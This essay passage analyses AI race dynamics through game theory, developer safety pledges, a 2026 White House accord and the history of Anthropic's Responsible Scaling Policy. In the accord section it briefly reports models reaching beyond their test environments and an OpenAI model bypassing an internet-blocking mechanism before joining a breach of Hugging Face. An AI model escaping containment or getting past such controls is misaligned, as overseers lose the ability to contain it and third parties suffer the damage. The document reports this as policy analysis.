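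A rescue might not need a vote. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) points out that private-equity firms with large AI investments also own life insurers, whose customers' claims pass to state guaranty funds if the insurers fail. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes looser rules for data centers and their debt as a covert bailout. This definition of a bailout is broad, since governments also relax rules for companies that are not in trouble.

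If a developer goes bankrupt, its models and data centers can keep running under new owners, whereas an order to stop would interrupt the service. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, refusing to shield developers from liability, said they could slow down whenever they wanted. But their spending contracts make slowing down expensive.

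Sacks's claim that rivals would fill the gap is plausible for one company, and it suggests that a regulator could halt a single unsafe developer without great harm. His later claim concerns the whole industry. If every leading developer relied on the same unsafe method, halting them all might do more harm than a government would accept, so each would have less reason to fear being halted for using it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes bank-style oversight to look for risks building up across several developers at once, with requirements based on each one's importance to the wider system.

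## Safety agreements between competing AI developers

In the five-bank example, each bank's best choice depended on how many others were gambling. AI developers often describe their own position similarly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company can slow only itself, so one that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world any safer. Whether a developer's promise can achieve more than a lone pause depends on what its rivals would gain by overtaking it.

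### Two games between developers

Suppose two developers each choose between Fast and Careful, which means testing each model fully before building the next. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer who chooses the row.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Fast gives each developer a better result whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off.

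If one developer binds itself to be careful, its rival can get a payoff of 3 by also being careful or 4 by going fast. The rival goes fast, and the bound developer gets 0, less than it would have gotten without the commitment.

Under a conditional agreement, each developer promises to be careful if the other signs too, and accepts a sanction *S* if an inspector catches it going fast, which happens with probability *p*. Going fast is then worth 4 − *pS*, compared with 3 for staying careful, so both stay careful if *pS* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the sanction has to exceed 4.

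Inspectors may also wrongly accuse a careful developer, with probability *f*. The sanction must then satisfy (*p* − *f*)*S* > 1 to deter cheating, but stay below 2/*f*, or a careful developer would be better off not signing. If *p* is 25% and *f* is 5%, any sanction between 5 and 40 works. If *p* stays at 25% and *f* rises to one in six or more, no sanction meets both conditions. Better tests of dangerous models would therefore help an agreement in cases where heavier fines cannot.

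Now suppose a developer gets 3 from overtaking a careful rival and 4 when both are careful, perhaps because customers avoid developers with poor safety records.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer is fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, known as the stag hunt, both developers will be careful if just one binds itself to be. Its rival then gets 4 by being careful and 3 by going fast, so it will be careful without any sanction. Without a commitment, both might still go fast, because each wants to be careful only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful too. An announcement may not reassure them, because even a developer that planned to go fast would promise to be careful in order to make its rival careful, which would bring it 3 instead of 1.

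A developer considering a unilateral commitment needs to know its rival's payoffs more than its own. If the rival has the payoffs of the first game, the commitment still yields 0, however much the committed developer values mutual care.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In either game, developers would rather all take care than all race, so public support for a joint slowdown does not show which game they are playing.

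Better evidence would come from what a developer does when it is confident that a rival is holding back. If one company delays a training run to fix a safety problem, its rivals would speed up in the first game and be willing to wait in the second. How companies negotiate is also informative. In the first game, each company wants strict monitoring of others and loopholes for itself. In the second, it should welcome inspectors, because it only needs to convince its rival that it is holding back too. Researchers could also estimate the payoffs by asking how much business a few months' lead brings and how much of the damage from a disaster would fall on the company that caused it.

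### Promises that depend on each other

Conditional promises can be circular. If each developer promises to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both are careful or both are fast. If one promises to match its rival and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives an example of this second problem, in which two shops each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's.

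Promises can avoid this circularity if each depends on the other side's promise instead of its conduct. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. With the payoffs of the first game, two flexible lawyers get 3 for each client, and any pairing with a tough lawyer gets 1 for each. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring a tough one, because a flexible lawyer never cooperates with someone who might take advantage.

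A developer could similarly promise to act carefully if a rival signs the same text, and it would lose nothing if no rival signed. But if both sides have hired tough lawyers, neither gains by being the only one to switch, so the good outcome still depends on someone making the offer.

Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, conditional commitment devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The theorem assumes that the devices work perfectly, so neither player can secretly break its commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that the parties have to reveal their commitment strategies, or even their models' source code, which may be impractical. Anthropic has made parts of its safety policy depend on what competitors do, so it would also need a way to find out what they are doing.

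Competition law is another obstacle. Kalai and colleagues note that when shops promise to match any competitor's price, the monopoly price can become the best choice for every seller. An agreement that lets rival developers slow down together works in much the same way.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a proposal for a "mutual auditor" that would test every participating developer's models for dangerous capabilities. A developer would pause certain work if its own model or a rival's failed. According to the paper, this could function as a coordinated restraint on output. A company that stops on its own has made no agreement, so unilateral promises, the kind that yield 0 in the first game, carry the least risk under competition law. An exemption from that law could make joint pauses legally safer, but critics of a slowdown already suspect that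 it would mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

### What the race models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race that only one team can win. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The model also includes how much teams mind losing to each other, called enmity, which ranges from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

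When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the other team would benefit from reducing its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces this to 40%. Adding teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, telling teams how they rank can increase it too, because they can better judge how much safety they must give up to win.

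Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information. The teams in the 2016 model choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

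If the risk per unit of time is constant once a firm is ahead of safety, two thresholds divide the results:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the two firms cannot sustain a safe pace, although racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a safe pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to make firms hold back. Safety research can therefore reduce racing as well as make models safer.

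The middle range resembles the first game played repeatedly. A firm holds back only because its rival would respond to racing by racing too. If the rival had promised to keep to a safe pace no matter what, the firm would race, because the extra profit would outweigh the risk. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Above the upper threshold, a firm can safely hold back whatever its rival does.

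Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation by delaying it. Suppose two developers play the first game every round, and each responds to a breach by going fast in every later round. If a developer can cheat for *n* rounds before its rival responds, it gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in each round afterwards, instead of a steady 3. Cheating is no better than cooperating as long as *dⁿ* is at least one third, where *d* is the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff this round. When *d* is 0.7, the threat can sustain cooperation if the delay is three rounds, but not if it is four.

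Fudenberg and Koh find a similar limit in the middle range when firms can use new models internally before anyone else sees them. They suggest that developers could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, track their internal progress. Their model counts only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to cooperate.

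In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether developers should have to join a safety agreement. In their model, unsafe development is faster by a factor *s* and costs less, but the developer risks losing everything it has gained. When *s* is 1.5, developers as a group do better with unsafe development if that risk is below 33%, and they choose safe development on their own if it is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better as a group with safe development but tend to choose unsafe development.

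A regulator that punishes all unsafe work has to know which range applies, or it may suppress useful innovation. Han and colleagues let pairs of developers agree to be safe. Developers who refuse to sign are not punished, but those who sign and then cheat are slowed down, either by an institution or by the other developer, which also sets itself back somewhat by retaliating. In simulations where developers copy successful competitors, these agreements produced good outcomes in all three ranges when the race was short.

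The model's weak point is its definition of a good outcome, which assumes that the risk-taking developer loses its gains in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. The model therefore counts a developer that declines to sign as an innovator when the risk is low. In reality, the public could bear most of the damage. The result supports voluntary agreements as a way to help developers who want to be safe, but it offers little insight into risks that developers would willingly impose on everyone else.

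### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a similar race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

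The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% made unsafe choices about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

In analyses the researchers had not planned, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the other player had just made one, and players who were behind took more risks. The second finding is less secure than the paper's title suggests. In the full model, the effect of race position after two safe choices is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves.

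Players responded to each other's moves, which is encouraging for conditional agreements because one side's restraint can spread. An early unsafe move can also start a race, even between people who are not especially keen on risk. Nobody in the experiment could make a binding promise, so it does not test whether an agreement would have helped. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the race with leading language models instead of people and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

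### Deposits and fees

A race is harder to control when both developers know when it will end. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both go fast. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to be careful in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026) shows how deposits can solve this problem. Suppose the first game lasts three rounds. After each of the first two, each developer deposits 0.6 with a neutral intermediary, which returns the money at the end to any developer that has kept to the agreement. In the last round, a developer would gain 1 by going fast but lose its deposits, which total 1.2. The developers pay voluntarily because refusing would end the cooperation, which is worth 2 per round to each of them. If they value next round's payoff at 90% of this round's,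 tying up the money costs each of them only about 0.17.

Only the intermediary has to make a binding promise, which is to follow a refund rule it sets before play begins. The theory is general and does not discuss AI developers, for whom the prize in the last round may be enormous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers similar deposits by states, warns that a deposit that seems very large today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and that the country might even be able to steal it back. A deposit could therefore stop being an effective deterrent when the temptation to break the agreement is strongest.

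*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a matchmaker that would help developers share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers that went around the matchmaker would avoid the fee, but the penalty would be exclusion from future deals. Since sharing also speeds up the race, the scheme helps only if the research makes up for the added speed. Kapelko shows that the scheme fails if too much of the research also makes models more capable, and that adding more deals does not fix this.

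### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The promises developers have actually made to governments are much simpler than these schemes. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having outsiders test their models before release and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

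Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they did not disclose, so these scores understate compliance to an unknown degree. But even if a company keeps a promise, the promise does little to reassure a rival when outsiders cannot check it.

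OpenAI made a more specific promise that month, which was to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received this computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

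OpenAI's promise had no yearly schedule, and the company did not publish the total needed to calculate 20%. The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because if a company's computing power triples each year, a fifth of today's stock is only about 2% of what it will have in two years. OpenAI apparently found even that too much to give up once the team had to compete with its products for chips.

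At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The last promise was a conditional commitment, but each company set the level that would trigger it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later scored 12 developers on whether their frameworks contained a clear policy to halt development. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at critical thresholds but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it could continue if a competitor had a similar model. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down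 a system.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing a model before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. No official body had the job of deciding who was right, and the company faced no penalty.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by developers as the weakest institutional design. The ratings are one person's judgment. Rost also points out that these commitments are what govern the most capable models.

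### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Five of the companies develop frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, makes chips. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

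The Accord asks developers to set up four layers of control.

| Layer | What the developer promises | Who would notice a breach first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | The staff running the controls |
| Internal checking team | To confirm that the controls work and that problems get fixed | The checking team |
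| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work | The auditor |
| Committee of independent directors | To oversee the other layers and receive their reports | The board |

The first layer covers threats such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for "robust" controls, but a company could argue that almost any serious effort is robust. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies already followed several of these practices and that their safeguards sometimes fail. One OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and later took part in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

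The second layer separates the people who check the controls from those who run them, but both work for the same employer. The third layer uses an outside auditor, but the developer selects it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. The concern is still reasonable, because an auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

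In the fourth layer, the auditor reports its findings to directors who can order changes. This may help a board that wants to be careful but does not know what its engineers are doing. It does little for a rival, which cannot respond to a breach it never hears about. The mutual auditor described earlier would have told the other developers about the breach.

A developer would lose very little by breaking the Accord. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Even if auditors caught every breach in the first game, the sanction would have to exceed 1 to deter a developer. The available sanctions are embarrassment and the possibility of a law. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to codify these measures, but Trump has resisted new safety rules, so the threat of a law is weak for now. Some governments,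 however, already attach penalties to developers' safety plans.

Embarrassment can work, and it seems to have worked in the Indonesian villages Olken studied, but the auditors there reported to the people who would vote in the next village election.

The Accord also leaves developers free to choose between Careful and Fast, because none of its four layers requires them to delay a model or stop training one. A company could comply fully and still race. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as a success. The Accord covers no Chinese developer, a gap that only an agreement between states is likely to close.

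In December the White House made part of the Accord easier to check. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that officials gave the signatories until December 31 to hire external auditors, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the December deadline, but not how much access the auditor gets. Even this could help if developers are playing the second game, because a credible audit might convince each of them that its rivals are probably being careful. In the first game, an audit would change nothing without a sanction.

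### Contracts that commit developers to speed

The same companies have made much firmer promises to their suppliers. Developers reserve computing power years ahead, often under contracts that require payment whether or not they use it. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them spanning several years.

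In the second game, suppose that going fast requires extra computing power that costs 2. The payoffs for Fast already include this cost, and a careful developer avoids it. If both developers sign contracts for the computing power before choosing between Fast and Careful, they have to pay the 2 either way, so the payoffs for Careful fall by 2.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 2, 2 | −2, 3 |
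| Developer is fast | 3, −2 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now does better by choosing Fast whatever its rival does, so the contracts have turned the second game into a prisoner's dilemma. Any contract costing more than 1 but less than 3 would have this effect. Above 3, the developers would no longer prefer mutual care to mutual racing. The contract changes the developers' choice because it removes what a careful developer would have saved, whereas the regulator's spending on a closure team left its choice unchanged.

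These contracts are much stronger commitment devices than the safety pledges. They state amounts and dates, so the supplier knows at once if a payment is missing. The supplier also has a strong incentive to collect, or to demand compensation for releasing the developer. *Who Can Say No?* argues that the capital behind the companies "bets on speed" and prevents them from slowing down.

That probably goes too far, since a contract for chips does not oblige a developer to train more powerful models with them. The developer could use them to serve customers, test existing models or do safety research, or rent them out. If it recovered more than 1 of the 2 this way, mutual care would again be worth more than overtaking a careful rival. But customers may leave for a competitor with better models, and the resale value of chips would fall if the whole industry slowed down.

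Developers could reduce the financial pressure not to pause by negotiating a contract clause that suspends their data center payments during a safety pause, with an outside evaluator deciding whether the pause is genuine. Suppliers would charge extra for this clause because they borrowed to build the data centers and would still have to repay their loans during a pause. A developer that paid the extra would give its rivals better evidence of its intentions than it would by signing another voluntary commitment at the White House.

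## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful AI models if its safeguards fell behind, whether or not its competitors stopped too. In a race, a developer that makes such a promise does well only if its rivals would rather match its caution than overtake it. Anthropic loosened the promise in 2024 and dropped it in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. It delayed new models in November 2026, although the promise no longer applied.

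### The promise of 2023

Anthropic made the promise in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked out the basic idea with METR that year. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that removed the promise, so he knows the policy well but is not a neutral witness.

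The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. The models of 2023 were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially easier than a search engine or textbook does, or if it showed an early ability to act on its own. A level 3 model needed stronger protection against theft of its weights and misuse by users.

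Anthropic timed its tests to catch a model before it became dangerous. It promised to test whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. Each test had to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the danger level. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold by the next and still be below that level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause. The company wrote, in a passage PC Gamer later quoted, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

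This was a conditional commitment triggered by a capability threshold, but Anthropic itself designed, ran and interpreted the tests. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it reviewed its own compliance after a year and found that one round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area could not establish the sixfold margin because nobody knew how to predict it reliably. Anthropic was candid about these lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk, but it responded partly by relaxing the rules it had missed. It doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

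### Wider escape clauses

The 2023 policy had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help prevent it. The company would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

The escape clause in version 2.0, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

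Ordinary competition could trigger the second clause. If Anthropic had four rivals near the frontier, each with an independent 20% chance of passing a threshold without proper safeguards, the probability that at least one would do so would be 59%. As the number of capable developers grows, such a clause becomes more likely to release careful developers from their pledges.

Karnofsky points out that METR's original proposal already included a clause like this. A developer could keep going if its rivals' risks were unacceptable and it had run out of other ways to prevent them, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Like the penalty *k* in the closure game, having to make that admission gives the developer a reason not to use the exception.

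### Who could rewrite the policy

Anthropic could also avoid a pause by changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees have a say in choosing directors, but the trustees cannot veto a change. A new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. This is like letting the regulator in the closure game lower *k* after it learns that the plant is unsafe.

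In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 protections for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4. Eight days before the launch, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That may be right, but Karnofsky writes that some people at the company had thought the standard did cover such employees, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. The original wording might have delayed the launch, but after a small edit to the policy Anthropic could keep to its schedule.

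Public criticism made it harder for Anthropic to make larger edits to the policy. Karnofsky complains that people came to treat it as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. He would have designed a far less ambitious policy if he had expected this. But no court or regulator would have enforced the promise, so that attitude was most of what held Anthropic to it. If outsiders had judged every revision purely on its merits, as he would prefer, the promise would have bound the company even less.

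### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither a powerful state nor their own staff could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment systematically. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

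The new policy added two kinds of public document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and grades itself against them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of finding jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. The deadline was January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an automated system met the goal on October 6, and the company removed the goal on October 19. A goal with a date and a comparison is much easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it would have faced only embarrassment if it had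 failed.

The October Roadmap also set a January 15, 2027 deadline for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic could keep this promise by publishing a proposal, without slowing its AI development.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trustees must also approve the report. If industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This keeps part of the burden that came with using the old escape clause.

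Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, keeps this structure. Since April, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

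Some conditional promises survive in an appendix about competitors.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
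| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

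In the first scenario, Anthropic can pause without losing its lead because nobody is close behind. In the second, it doesn't have to pause alone. If the race is close and even one rival is careless, neither promise applies. In the earlier example with four rivals, all four are careful only 41% of the time. The appendix therefore makes no promise for the situation in which a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners, although Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

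The second scenario is also circular, like any promise to match a rival's conduct. If every developer made the same promise, they could all keep it without strong safeguards.

Anthropic decides whether a scenario applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its judgment. It also defines "highly capable", and has revised that definition twice since February. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

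The July revision settled how the test applies when AI speeds up research while other sources of progress dwindle. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since ninefold is two successive threefold gains, but the test is not met because the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. That definition is reasonable, but an outsider would find it very hard to check because it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI.

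### Does a lone pause help?

Karnofsky's main argument for dropping the pause is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped, the rest would continue, and he thinks some companies not far behind would see its absence as an opportunity. Anthropic would lose its ability to study the most capable models and its influence over how others build them. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic took the same position in June. The company said that a pause by a single developer would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop together and verify that the others had stopped.

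Karnofsky also denies that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma. If some developers would rather race than have everyone be careful, they would gain nothing from a joint agreement. He does not name the companies he has in mind, which makes his claim hard to test.

But every developer can make the same argument against pausing alone. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that if it paused alone, 8 of the 10 points would remain, so none of them pauses.

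A second reply is that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, while the safety standards it encourages are still far too low. He was answering *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Amodei adds that a company that is not the leader can still raise standards by example, though less powerfully. If he is right on both points, a pause would slow rivals somewhat, and Anthropic would lose only part of its influence.

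Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Karnofsky's argument is strongest against a pause of several years that no other developer matches, and much weaker against a delay of a few weeks, after which Anthropic would still be near the front.

### The temptation to deny a threshold

Karnofsky's second argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, at great cost and, he thinks, with little public benefit. He recalls feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

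Suppose a pause would cost a company 100, and it would lose 300 if outsiders discovered that it had wrongly denied crossing a threshold. If the chance of discovery is 20%, denial costs 60 on average, less than the cost of pausing, so the company denies crossing the threshold. If admitting it led only to an unflattering report, at a cost of 10, the company would admit it.

Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". In August, under the new policy, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that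 Anthropic also disclosed an internal model apparently stronger than its best public one, but was not slowing development broadly.

The new policy may well have made Anthropic more candid, but a threshold does not restrain a company that loses only 10 by declaring it. Outside evaluators could also make the company honest. If they raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the company would lose 150 by denying that it had reached the threshold, so it would admit it even though it then had to pause. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports letting outsiders judge whether the threshold has been reached as much as it supports dropping the pause.

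### Rules that age badly

The third argument is that a company cannot write good rules far in advance. Staff understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky sees no way to build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. He says a target like this leads people to try long shots that will probably waste resources, or to satisfy the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable.

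A supporter of the pause could reply that it was meant for this case, since its purpose is to stop Anthropic from building a dangerous model that it cannot protect from theft. The burden of pausing shows that the rule is demanding, but not that it is wrong.

In the central banking model, a rigid rule is better than discretion when the temptation to break it is large compared with the shocks that make it unsuitable. Karnofsky's examples of outdated requirements suggest the shocks are large. But the pressure on risk assessments that he describes suggests the temptation is large too, which strengthens the case for a binding rule.

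Anthropic could have kept the old text and used its escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky thinks this might have been reasonable, but that it would have left employees working with two incompatible plans. He also thinks it would have shown other developers that a company can scrap such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. They could have drawn much the same lesson from an early rewrite, although that at least gives outsiders time to object.

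### Neither shown safe nor shown dangerous

Karnofsky's last argument is about a "grey zone", in which the evidence doesn't establish whether a model's risk is low or high. When Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025, it could no longer show convincingly that its models gave little help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after much effort that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects future models to stay in this zone for a long time. He argues that a company that paused there would seem to be crying wolf, and that governments would not act.

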